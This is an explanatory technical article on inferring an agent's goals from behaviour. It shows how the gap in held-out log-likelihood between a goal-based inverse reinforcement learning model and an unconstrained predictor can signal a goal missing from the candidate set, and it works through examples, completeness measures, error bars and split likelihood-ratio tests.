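# Prediction gaps between goal-based models and unconstrained predictors as a sign of a missing goal

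## Why might a better predictor reveal a missing goal?

People routinely explain behavior by naming a goal. An economist infers what car buyers value from the cars they buy, and an engineer infers what drivers want from the routes they take. The observer starts with a candidate set, which is the list or family of goals under consideration, and looks for the one that best fits the recorded behavior. But the behavior may be driven by a missing goal, meaning one outside the set, and comparing the candidates with one another will not reveal this.

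One check is to train a second model on the same behavior without building in a goal, then test it and the goal-based model on held-out behavior. If the goal-free model predicts much better, the behavior contains regularities that the candidate goals do not explain. The predictive gap is the difference between the two models' scores.

### From a goal to a prediction

The observer tries to predict the agent's policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Economists also use "policy" to mean taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of two fields that infer preferences from choices. A reward function expresses a goal numerically by giving a value to each state or outcome. Chess has a short one that gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nobody can write down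 in advance the reward function of a commuter choosing a route.

A reward function on its own predicts nothing. To know that a driver dislikes traffic is not yet to know how often she will take the back road. A goal-based model therefore has two parts, a goal and a rule that turns goals into actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the term "model of behavior" for the rule. The simplest rule is that the agent always takes the best action, but then a single mistake would refute every goal on the list. Most work uses a softer rule, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces to the psychologist Duncan Luce's work of 1959. For a single decision it reads:

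P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions gives the probability of each action. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the agent chooses between them at random when β = 0, takes the better one 73% of the time when β = 1, and takes it about 95% of the time when β = 3. This share approaches 100% as β grows without limit. When decisions come in sequence, an action's value includes the reward it is expected to lead to later, and the result is a soft-optimal policy.

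The randomness in this formula has two interpretations. In the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust describe, people always choose what is best for them, but the observer sees only part of what they take into account, and the unseen part looks like noise. An early Bayesian method in machine learning instead treated the randomness as the agent's error. In both cases, β accounts for whatever the model's goal fails to explain. If an observer fits the wrong goal to orderly behavior, β will tend to come out low, and the agent will appear careless when the observer has actually misunderstood it.

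Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard name for inferring a reward function from observed behavior. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. In the Bayesian version, the observer assigns a prior probability to each possible reward function, uses a rule such as the one above to calculate how probable each one makes the recorded actions, and updates. The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps application that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But the method always searches within some family of rewards. A common choice is a weighted sum of listed features, such as distance and traffic, and no setting of the weights can express a concern that the features do not capture. Rawat and Rust, summarizing a 2010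 argument by the computer scientist Brian Ziebart and colleagues, accept that features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about."

### Prediction without a goal

Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning on an agent's recorded behavior to predict its action in each situation, without inferring a reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts cloning with inverse reinforcement learning, using the example of a driver crossing a city. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what the driver prefers, perhaps roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, and can apply that preference at intersections the driver never visited. Cloning's narrower learning is a serious weakness for a robot that has to act, because small errors carry the robot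 into situations the examples do not cover. It matters less to an observer who only wants to predict the agent's next recorded action, since the agent's own behavior then determines which situations come up. Cloning also meets the observer's need for a model that does not assume the actions serve any purpose.

A sequence model is an unconstrained predictor that uses the history as well as the present situation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines a "device" generally, as any function from the inputs and outputs so far to probabilities for the next output. In the paper's example, an object moves around a grid, and the device predicts its next move from its last move and the type of cell in front of it. There are 24 possible contexts with four moves in each, which gives about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules, one of which is to follow the walls. Larger sequence models, such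 as those behind text generators, can use far longer histories, so they can pick up habits, alternations and changes of plan that a model of the present situation alone would miss.

### Why a ranking cannot show that the true goal is absent

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate goal's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded behavior under that candidate. It then divides each product by the sum of the products over all the candidates. This division causes a problem because it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one even when every candidate is wrong.

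Suppose an observer records 70 visits by a bird to a garden with four feeders. The observer considers three possible goals: getting the most food, flying the shortest distance, and keeping away from people. The observer starts with equal confidence in each. In fact, the bird goes wherever its mate is. All the numbers here are invented.

| Candidate goal | Average probability given to each actual visit | Likelihood of all 70 visits | Posterior probability |
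|---|---|---|---|
| Most food | 0.30 | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁷ | 99.1% |
| Shortest flight | 0.28 | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.8% |
| Fewest people | 0.27 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.1% |

(The average is geometric, so raising it to the 70th power gives the likelihood.) The posterior for food is 99.1%. Yet the food model gives the feeder the bird chose a probability of only 0.30, when a blind guess among four feeders would give 0.25. After 140 visits of the same kind, the posterior for food passes 99.99%, but the predictions are no better. A small advantage per visit, multiplied over many visits, makes it nearly certain which candidate is best, but doesn't show whether that candidate predicts well.

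Real model comparisons have the same problem. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* (Li and Dunson, 2016) notes that a poor model can receive a high probability when its competitors are very poor. As data accumulate, the posterior in standard cases converges on the candidate closest to the truth, even if that candidate is far from it. When two candidates are equally far from the truth, chance can determine which one the posterior favors. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), which studies how biologists choose among evolutionary trees, illustrates this with a fair coin and two wrong models of it, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. If 1,000 tosses give 506 heads and 494 tails, the odds in favor of the second model are 1.5 to the power of 12, or about 130 to 1, and its posterior exceeds 99%. A fair coin will produce an imbalance at least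 that large, in either direction, in roughly seven runs out of ten. Even when one wrong model is closer to the truth, the other can be strongly favored. In one of the simulated comparisons, the worse model received a posterior above 99% in about 5% of the datasets.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that posterior probabilities over a set of models do not reveal what is wrong with those models. To find that out, a statistician has to compare a fitted model with data, including data not used in the fitting. Their example is a model of American voting in which income had the same effect in every state. Plots of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that the model fit poorly. Letting the effect vary by state revealed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.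 Ranking the original models would not have revealed this, because none of them let the effect vary.

One could instead add "none of the above" to the list. *Introducing doubt in Bayesian model comparison* (2008) reserves some probability for a model that nobody has specified, and sets the amount so that false doubt about a correct model stays at a chosen average level, such as 1%. In a trial where the data came from a model outside the list, doubt about the only known model rose enough to signal that a better one probably existed. This is close to an alarm for a missing goal, but it doesn't provide an actual competing model whose predictions the observer can inspect.

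### What the second predictor adds

The food model's low score of 0.30 has two possible explanations. The bird may be following a goal that the observer has not thought of, or it may be choosing nearly at random, with food as a faint influence. In the second case, no goal is missing and no model can score above 0.30. To tell the two cases apart, the observer needs to know how predictable the bird is.

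An unconstrained predictor can estimate how predictable the bird's choices are. Suppose one is trained on part of the bird's record, with the same information about each visit that the goal-based models received, including where the mate was. If it gives the chosen feeder an average probability of 0.70 on later visits, then the behavior is far from random, and most of its order has nothing to do with food, distance or people as the three models represent them. If the predictor had averaged only about 0.30, as the goal-based models did, the observer would have no such evidence. The test uses later visits because a flexible model can score well on its training data by memorizing them. Li and Dunson use the same approach for statistical models in general. They score each candidate by its distance from a flexible reference model that stands in for the unknown truth, so a candidate can do badly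 in absolute terms even if it beats all its rivals.

Using prediction to decide questions about goals goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes the "intentional strategy". The strategy is to predict a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and assuming it will act to further its goals. In a typical chess position, this narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. But crediting a lectern with a wish to stay at the center of the civilized world does not help us predict anything, because we already knew it would not move and chose the wish to fit. For Dennett, ascribing goals is justified where it gives us predictive power we would not otherwise have.

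*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this view into a number. Suppose a mouse moves toward a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The best model in which the mouse wants the cheese predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, and the difference of 0.19 measures how far the mouse's behavior is directed at the cheese. This measure compares the goal-based model with chance, whereas the predictive gap compares it with the best goal-free predictor available. A perfect goal-free predictor of this mouse would also score −0.50, because one move in five is random. The gap is therefore zero: the mouse pursues the cheese imperfectly, but the cheese accounts for everything predictable about its moves. For the bird, food predicts slightly better than chance but leaves most of the pattern unexplained.

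Dennett also gives a reason for caution about what a better predictor proves. He imagines Martians who can forecast every movement of a stockbroker from physics alone, without thinking of him as wanting anything. Their success would not show that he has no goals. In Dennett's view, they would be missing a real pattern, since the broker could have placed the same order through countless different movements of finger and voice. Like the Martians, an unconstrained predictor can forecast behavior without identifying the goals behind it. It can show that there is order the listed goals do not explain, but not that a missing goal is the source. The goal-based model may instead predict less well because its rule for turning goals into actions does not allow for how the agent plans or errs. The gap may also come from habits that serve no goal, or from the unconstrained predictor's greater flexibility.

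## How is the gap calculated?

Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two routes, one shorter than the other by a fixed amount. The observer's only candidate goal is to take the shorter route, and the robot takes it 74% of the time. A soft-optimal policy matches that rate when β times the difference in value between the routes is 1.05. For a robot that took the shorter route 90% of the time, the product would be 2.20, so this robot looks rather careless. But it may be choosing quite reliably and have a second goal that the observer has not listed, and the fitted β would be the same.

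### Low β as an alarm

Robotics researchers have nevertheless used β itself to detect missing goals. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposed this for robots that people correct by pushing them, and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended it to full demonstrations. The robot estimates β together with the weights that a person gives to a list of features. The weights have a fixed overall size, because doubling them all and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged. If the most probable β falls below a threshold for every setting of the weights, no goal built from these features explains the behavior well. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

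In one test, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal, with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. It had no feature for the distance to a person's body. When people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, the robot spread probability evenly over the possible weights and settled on the lowest values of β.

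β was also sometimes high when a goal was missing and low when none was. When people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies happened to avoid the laptop too, so the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Carelessness had the opposite effect. One good laptop demonstration put the most probable β at about 100, but pooling all 12 brought it down to about 1, because two people had let the cup come too close. People also looked noisy when they tried to keep the cup near the table, because the robot's formula favored lowering it at once and most of them lowered it gradually.

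The method still had some value as a safeguard. In a later study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it during a task. When the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, a robot that estimated β from each push came significantly closer to the intended behavior than one with a fixed β. When the robot had the feature, the two did not differ significantly. But Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β could result from either a missing goal or a wrong rule for turning goals into actions.

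Later work kept the β test and had robots ask people for information. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot that finds β below the threshold asks a person to teach it a new feature by moving its arm, for example from above a laptop to somewhere safer. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people teach by moving the objects instead. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β, which represents how consistently the person attends to it. Because the formula multiplies this β by the feature's weight, a person who does not care about the laptop behaves the same as one who was not paying attention to it, so the robot has to ask which is the case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that behavior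 alone does not determine how a policy divides into a goal and a way of planning.

The predictive gap does not attempt that division. It only separates randomness from order that the listed goals leave unexplained.

### The definition and what it measures

Let h stand for everything on record before a decision, including the present situation and the history, and let a stand for the action the agent then takes. The goal-based model gives that action the probability p(a|h), and the unconstrained predictor gives it q(a|h). The predictive gap is the average, over all decisions in the held-out episodes, of

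log q(a|h) − log p(a|h)

The gap is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A gap of 0.1 nats means that the unconstrained predictor assigns the agent's actual choices about 1.11 times as much probability per decision as the goal-based model does, as a geometric average, since e^0.1 is about 1.11.

To see what this number estimates, let π(a|h) be the agent's true policy. The observer does not know π, but can add and subtract its logarithm without changing anything:

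log q − log p = (log π − log p) − (log π − log q)

Now take the average over the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes in them. The average of log π − log p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to p, written KL(π‖p). It is the log probability that an observer loses, per decision, by predicting with p instead of the true policy:

KL(π‖p) = average over h of Σ π(a|h) × log [π(a|h) / p(a|h)]

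where the sum runs over the available actions. The same holds for q, so

expected gap = KL(π‖p) − KL(π‖q)

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the same kind of identity to express how much worse a fitted policy predicts than the best policy in its class.

The subtraction removes the effect of the agent's own randomness. Each model's loss (its average negative log probability) is the entropy of the agent's policy plus the model's divergence from that policy. The entropy is the loss that would remain even if a model matched the policy exactly. It is the same for both models, so it cancels.

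KL(π‖p) is zero only if the goal-based model gives the right probabilities in every situation the agent meets. A missing goal makes it positive, but so does a wrong rule for turning goals into actions or a mistake about the agent's options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she notices only their flashy package. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper peanuts concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

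KL(π‖q) measures the unconstrained predictor's error, which may come from too little data or an inability to represent the pattern. A divergence is never negative, so this error can only reduce the expected gap. On average, then, the gap understates how far the goal-based model is from the agent's policy, unless q is perfect, in which case the two are equal. If q is worse than p, the expected gap is negative.

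Both divergences also depend on what h contains. If the agent responds to something that h leaves out, its response appears random under both models, and a missing goal that depends on the omitted information may produce no gap.

### The forks in numbers

Suppose the robot from the beginning of this section likes to pass windows. At 80% of the forks there is no window, and the robot takes the shorter route with probability 0.9. At the other 20% there is a window on the longer route, and the robot takes that route with probability 0.9. Overall, it takes the shorter route with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The difference in length between the two routes is the same at every fork, so a model that uses only length has to make the same prediction each time, and its best prediction is that the robot takes the shorter route with probability 0.74.

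| Predictor | Probability of the shorter route, no window | Probability of the shorter route, window on the longer one | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Goal-based model | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.573 |
| Ideal predictor | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.325 |

The goal-based model's loss is −(0.74 × ln 0.74 + 0.26 × ln 0.26) = 0.573. The ideal predictor's loss is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.325, because at every fork it gives a probability of 0.9 to the route the robot takes nine times in ten. The gap is 0.573 − 0.325 = 0.248 nats per decision, so the ideal predictor gives the robot's choices about 28% more probability than the goal-based model does.

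A careless robot that took the shorter route with probability 0.74 at every fork would have the same fitted β, and the goal-based model would have the same loss of 0.573. But no predictor could do better, so the gap would be zero.

Scoring the two kinds of fork separately gives a difference in loss of 0.917 nats at forks with a window and 0.081 nats at forks without one. The window forks are a fifth of the total but account for about three quarters of the window robot's gap. The rest comes from the other forks, where the goal-based model underestimates how reliably the robot takes the shorter route because it is also fitted to the window forks.

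A real predictor will fall short of the ideal. If it has learned the right pattern but gives the likelier route a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, its loss is 0.362 and the gap shrinks to 0.211. Overconfidence can reduce the gap further. A predictor that gives the likelier route 0.999 picks the right route as often as the ideal one, but its loss is 0.692, because it gives a probability of only 0.001 to the route taken in one choice out of ten. The gap is then −0.119, even though the goal-based model is still missing a goal. If the record does not show where the windows are, even a perfect predictor can only give a probability of 0.74, and the gap disappears.

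### From a behavioral record to a gap

The observer first divides the record into training data and test data, keeping each episode (one complete run, such as a trip from start to destination) whole. Decisions within a trip have much in common, so if a trip were split between the two, a flexible predictor could score well by recognizing the trip, which would inflate the gap. For the same reason, when the record covers many people and the question is about people in general, the observer keeps each person's data together. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler 2026), a study of how much economic models predict and rule out, does this with each person's answers.

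The observer must also choose settings for flexible predictors, such as the number of layers in a neural network. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to choose them on a separate validation set and keep the test set for the final score. If data are scarce, the observer can divide the record into, say, ten parts, fit the models on nine, test them on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Averaging the ten results uses all the data without testing a model on decisions it was fitted to.

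Next, the observer fits both models to the same training episodes. To fit the goal-based model, the observer finds the goal and the β that make the recorded actions most probable. The observer fits the unconstrained predictor by behavioral cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two methods can share one objective, the likelihood of the agent's actions, and differ only in the policies they search. Cloning searches a class of policies directly, while the goal-based method searches only the soft-optimal policies of the rewards it allows. Using the same objective for both models rules out a difference in training objectives as the cause of a gap.

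Choosing among several candidate goals should also happen during fitting. Picking the candidate that does best on the test episodes would overstate the goal-based model's accuracy and make the gap too small.

Both models then predict the same held-out decisions from the same information, and the observer averages the differences in log probability. A model that gives zero probability to something the agent does has an infinite loss. This rules out a goal-based model whose agent never errs, unless the real agent never errs either. A predictor that only counts past actions can also have an infinite loss if the agent does something new. The usual fix is to give every available action at least a small probability.

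Finally, the observer scores a uniform guess on the same decisions. With k options, its loss is log k, which is 0.693 nats for two options and 1.386 for four. A goal-based model that does no better than this has learned nothing useful about the agent. The uniform guess also gives the gap a scale, since 0.2 nats may be most of the possible improvement over guessing for one agent and a small part of it for another.

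### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, build this scale into a measure. They note that an accuracy of 55% would be strikingly good for predicting whether a stock will rise from its past prices, and extremely poor for predicting the motion of the Earth. To judge a model, one has to know how well the best possible model would do with the same information. They define completeness as the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that the model attains:

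completeness = (naive loss − model's loss) / (naive loss − lowest achievable loss)

For the window robot, completeness is (0.693 − 0.573) / (0.693 − 0.325) = 0.120 / 0.368, or 33%. The gap of 0.248 nats is the remaining 67% of the achievable improvement. The gap is an amount of log probability, while completeness is a proportion.

The lowest achievable loss is easy to find when the agent faces the same few situations many times. Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table, which stores the best prediction for each situation in the training data. The robot's table would have two entries, one for forks with a window and one for forks without. A lookup table doesn't work for most records of behavior, because many situations occur only once. Liang instead describes using a flexible learner, such as a neural network, as a stand-in for the best possible predictor. The stand-in's loss is usually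 somewhat too high, which makes the denominator too small and makes the goal-based model look more complete than it is.

Completeness also depends on the mix of situations, as Fudenberg and colleagues stress when discussing the choice of experiments. If only 5% of the forks had a window, the robot would take the shorter route 86% of the time, and the goal-based model would be 78% complete. If half of them had one, the robot would take each route equally often, and completeness would be zero, even though its goals would be the same. A completeness figure therefore describes an agent in a particular environment. Published values for human behavior range from about a quarter to nearly 100%, and each applies to a particular set of tasks.

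### The best candidate or the average candidate

The calculation so far scores the goal-based model using the parameter values that predict best. Einsiedler calls the corresponding measure fitted completeness. Probabilistic completeness, also Einsiedler's term, instead uses the model's average loss over all candidate values, weighted by a distribution of how plausible they are that is fixed before seeing the data. It can never be higher than fitted completeness, because the average loss cannot be lower than the lowest loss.

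Her toy example involves predicting a number in each of two situations, where the true averages are 0.15 and 0.62. The theory has one adjustable parameter, θ, and predicts θ² for the first situation and θ for the second. The best value of θ is about 0.51, which gives predictions of 0.26 and 0.51 and a fitted completeness of 78%. If the theory's supporters don't know the best value in advance and instead hold a spread of values around 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.08, its probabilistic completeness is only 66%.

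Averaging the losses also gives a different gap from averaging the predictions, even when the robot and the candidate goal are the same. Suppose an observer of the window robot does not fit β and considers two values equally plausible, one that gives the shorter route a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.9. Their losses are 0.616 and 0.677, which average to 0.646 and give a gap of 0.321. If the observer averages the two probabilities first, the prediction is 0.75, the loss is 0.573, and the gap is back to 0.248.

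For detecting a missing goal, using the loss of the best-fitting candidate is fairer than averaging the losses of all candidates. The gap should show whether any candidate goal can account for the behavior, but poor candidates raise the average even when another candidate fits well. With an average, an observer could widen the gap just by adding absurd goals to the list.

Combining predictions makes sense when the record comes from many agents who may want different things. Einsiedler shows this by letting the people in the toy example differ and scoring how well the theory predicts the whole distribution of outcomes. The single best value of θ was 78% complete as a description of the average person, but it is only 34% complete on this measure, while the spread of values reaches 62%. If an observer fits one goal to a mixed population, part of the gap may come from differences among its members,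 even when each member's goal is in the candidate set.

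## How large must the gap be, and what can a small one hide?

The window robot's gap of 0.248 nats is a long-run average. An observer with a hundred held-out forks might measure 0.15 or 0.35, and even when the goal-based model is missing no goal, the measured gap will rarely be exactly zero. The observer therefore needs to know how much of a measured gap could be due to chance.

### Sampling error

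Since the gap is an average of differences, one for each decision, the observer can estimate its error from those differences alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two language models on the same questions, and the formula carries over:

standard error of the gap = √(variance of the differences / number of decisions)

For the window robot, the variance is 0.397, so 100 independent forks give a standard error of 0.063. If the measured gap is 0.248, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.37. Calculating a separate error for each model's loss and combining the two would give 0.080, because that method ignores that the same decisions tend to be hard for both models. When the robot makes a rare detour at a fork without a window, both models' scores drop, and much of the drop cancels in the difference. Reducing the error from 0.080 to 0.063 through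 extra data alone would take over 60% more forks.

On a test of 164 programming problems, two language models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired comparison. In a paired comparison, they must differ by about 8 points (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

The formula assumes independent decisions, but decisions within an episode are seldom independent. A trip down a shopping street passes many windows, so its forks all favor the unconstrained predictor. Suppose each trip has ten forks, and the differences at any two of them have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, the standard error rises to 0.105, and the lower end of the interval falls to 0.04. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test with many questions about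 each passage, where accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

A simple remedy is to resample whole episodes. The observer draws episodes at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and calculates the gap for that draw. The observer repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021) compared this with resampling single steps, using each method to estimate the error in a calculation of expected reward for a simulated agent that walks along a cliff. Resampling episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of errors, while resampling steps gave an irregular and incorrect one. If the observer kept each person's data together when dividing the record, they should resample by person rather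 than by episode.

### The split likelihood-ratio test

Intervals of this kind are approximations that become reliable only with many episodes. They also compare two particular fitted models, whereas the observer wants to know whether any candidate goal could have produced the behavior. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, devised a test that addresses that question and limits false alarms at any sample size. Applied to goals, it works as follows:

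1. Divide the episodes at random into two halves.
2. Train the unconstrained predictor on the first half.
3. Calculate the likelihood that this predictor gives to all the actions in the second half.
4. Find the candidate goal and β that make those same actions most probable, and calculate that likelihood.
5. Divide the first likelihood by the second. If the ratio exceeds 20, raise the alarm.

The threshold is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats in total over the second half. If one of the candidate goals did produce the behavior, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. For a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the threshold would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

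The fourth step deliberately fits the goal to the test data. This makes the goal-based model look more accurate than it is, so the gap is not ordinarily calculated this way, but the proof depends on that bias.

Suppose that no goal is missing, so that one of the candidates, with some β and the assumed rule for turning goals into actions, generated the record. Let L(π) be the likelihood of the second half under that true combination, L(q) its likelihood under the predictor, and L(p) its likelihood under the best-fitting candidate. The observer does not know π, but the search in step 4 included it, so L(p) is at least as large as L(π). Therefore

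L(q) / L(p) ≤ L(q) / L(π)

The ratio on the right has an average of 1. To see why, take a single fork where the robot really chooses the shorter route with probability 0.74 and the predictor says 0.90. The ratio is 0.90/0.74 if the robot takes the shorter route and 0.10/0.26 if it takes the longer one, so its average is

0.74 × (0.90/0.74) + 0.26 × (0.10/0.26) = 0.90 + 0.10 = 1

The true probabilities cancel and leave the sum of the predictor's probabilities, which is 1 for any predictor. The same cancellation happens at each later decision, given everything before it, so the product over the second half also averages 1.

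Markov's inequality completes the proof. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can exceed 20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. The test's ratio is never larger than this quantity, so the same limit applies to it.

The argument holds even when decisions depend on each other, as long as we can calculate the likelihood of one half given the other, as Wasserman and colleagues note. It also holds for a poor predictor, provided its probabilities sum to 1 and it has not seen the second half. A badly trained predictor will fail to detect some missing goals, but it cannot raise the false alarm rate above 5%.

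The search for the best candidate has to succeed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when actions have random outcomes, the likelihood of a goal is in general non-convex, so a search can stop at a local peak. If it stops 1 nat short of the true maximum, the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 5% to about 14%. Wasserman and colleagues show that one can instead divide by any number known to be at least as large as the maximum. This keeps the 5% limit but makes the alarm harder to trigger.

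An alarm, like a gap, is evidence against the whole goal-based model, which includes the soft-optimal rule and the single β for the entire record as well as the candidate goals. A robot whose goal depends only on distance, but which drifts left when unsure, would also eventually set off the alarm, even though its goal is on the list.

The result also depends on which episodes end up in which half. To reduce this dependence, the observer can swap the halves, run the test again and average the two ratios, or average the ratios from many random splits. The averaged ratio still has a mean of at most 1 when no goal is missing, so the threshold stays at 20. The guarantee no longer holds if the observer picks the split with the largest ratio.

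An observer who watches the agent continuously can use another version of the test. The observer retrains the predictor as data arrive, using only past decisions, and refits the goal to all the data so far. The probability that the ratio ever passes 20 by mistake is still at most 5%, however long the observer watches.

These guarantees make the test less sensitive. In a simulation by Wasserman and colleagues with an allowed error rate of 10%, the real rate was close to zero, and another test without a guarantee detected more. Takatsu (2025) explains in *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* why error rates so far below the allowed level are common. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) puts the loss of efficiency in well-behaved models at a factor of about 2 to 4. Sensitivity falls further when the goal has many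 adjustable weights. Each weight that the observer fits to the second half typically raises the goal's log likelihood by about half a nat, so a reward function with 100 weights can start with an advantage of 50 nats.

### Significance and size

The alarm triggers when the total advantage reaches 3.0 nats, and this total grows with the number of decisions. An average advantage of 0.003 nats per decision is enough if the second half has 1,000 decisions, and 0.000003 nats is enough if it has a million.

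Suppose a robot takes the shorter route 75% of the time when it lies to the left and 73% when it lies to the right, while the goal-based model predicts 74% for both. The gap is 0.00026 nats, so the better model gives each choice about 0.03% more probability on average. Some 11,500 decisions would typically be enough to set off the alarm, though few observers would call such a small left-right difference a missing goal. Fudenberg and colleagues remark that most sets of models are at least slightly wrong. With enough data and a good predictor, an alarm is therefore almost certain, and it is little evidence of how wrong the goals are.

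The observer should report the gap with its interval, along with the goal-based model's completeness. No single value separates important gaps from trivial ones, but the observer can choose a margin before seeing the results, for example 0.02 nats, or about 2% more probability per decision. If the whole interval lies above the margin, the gap is too large to dismiss. If the whole interval lies below it, the gap is small. If the interval includes the margin, the result is inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, which follow the same logic, to check whether a language model's behavior has changed. These tests require positive evidence that a difference is small, not just the absence of an alarm.

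### Rare behavior

Even a gap that is reliably small can hide a strong goal. For the original window robot, an ideal predictor gains 0.248 nats per fork on average, so it needs about 3.0/0.248 = 12 forks to reach the threshold. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test that has the same guarantee and is certain to detect the missing goal eventually can need fewer on average. Individual runs vary widely. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, simulated the simpler problem of telling a coin that lands heads 65% of the time from a fair one. Reaching a ratio of 20 took 68 tosses on average, with a standard deviation of 53.

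Now let the windows become rarer. The robot behaves exactly as before at each kind of fork, and the observer refits β each time.

| Forks with a window | Average gap in nats | Gap at window forks | Average forks needed, at least | Window forks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.248 | 0.92 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0.080 | 1.46 | 38 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.017 | 1.69 | 174 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.0018 | 1.75 | 1,708 | 1.7 |

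As windows become rarer, the average gap shrinks almost to nothing, but the gap at window forks grows. This happens because the goal-based model, now fitted almost entirely to ordinary forks, assigns a higher probability to the robot taking the shorter route. About two window forks are enough in every row, and the record has to be long only because those forks are rare. When windows appear at 1% of forks, a record of 174 forks has a 17% chance of containing none. The average record needed is also longer than the table's minimum, at about 250 forks. Each detour past a window adds about 2.1 nats at once, so a second detour is needed and takes the total past the required amount.

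An average gap of 0.017 nats can also come from a robot that takes the shorter route 95% of the time when it lies to the left and 84% when it lies to the right. This robot's gap is spread thinly over every decision. To tell it from the window robot, the observer has to find which decisions the gap comes from. One way is to sort the held-out decisions by how much the two models' predictions disagree, and only then look at what the agent did. For the window robot, nearly all the disagreement is in 1% of the forks. The order matters because an observer who searches for groups after seeing the actions will always find some group with a large gap.

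The split test should include the ordinary forks as well as the window forks, because the ordinary forks show that the robot is not careless. With the window forks alone, the observer would have to refit β to them, and at β = 0 the goal-based model becomes a coin flip. The gap then falls from 1.69 to 0.37 nats, and detection takes about eight window forks instead of two.

The average gap weights each situation by how often it occurs, not by how much it matters. If the agent could do the most harm in rare situations, a gap of 0.017 nats is not reassuring.

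### Weak predictors and missing situations

The gap may also be small because the predictor is poor. Polson and colleagues show that the log ratio grows, on average, by the expected gap with each observation. For the original window robot, the predictor that gives the likelier route a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9 needs about 14 forks instead of 12. With the overconfident predictor that gives it 0.999, the gap is negative, and the log ratio falls by about 12 nats every 100 forks. Collecting more test data then makes an alarm less likely, even though the goal is still missing.

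Rare behavior makes this worse, because the predictor must learn the pattern from the first half before it can show an advantage on the second. If windows appear at 1% of forks and the first half has 100 forks, there is a 37% chance that none of them has a window. No learning method could then discover from that half that the robot likes windows.

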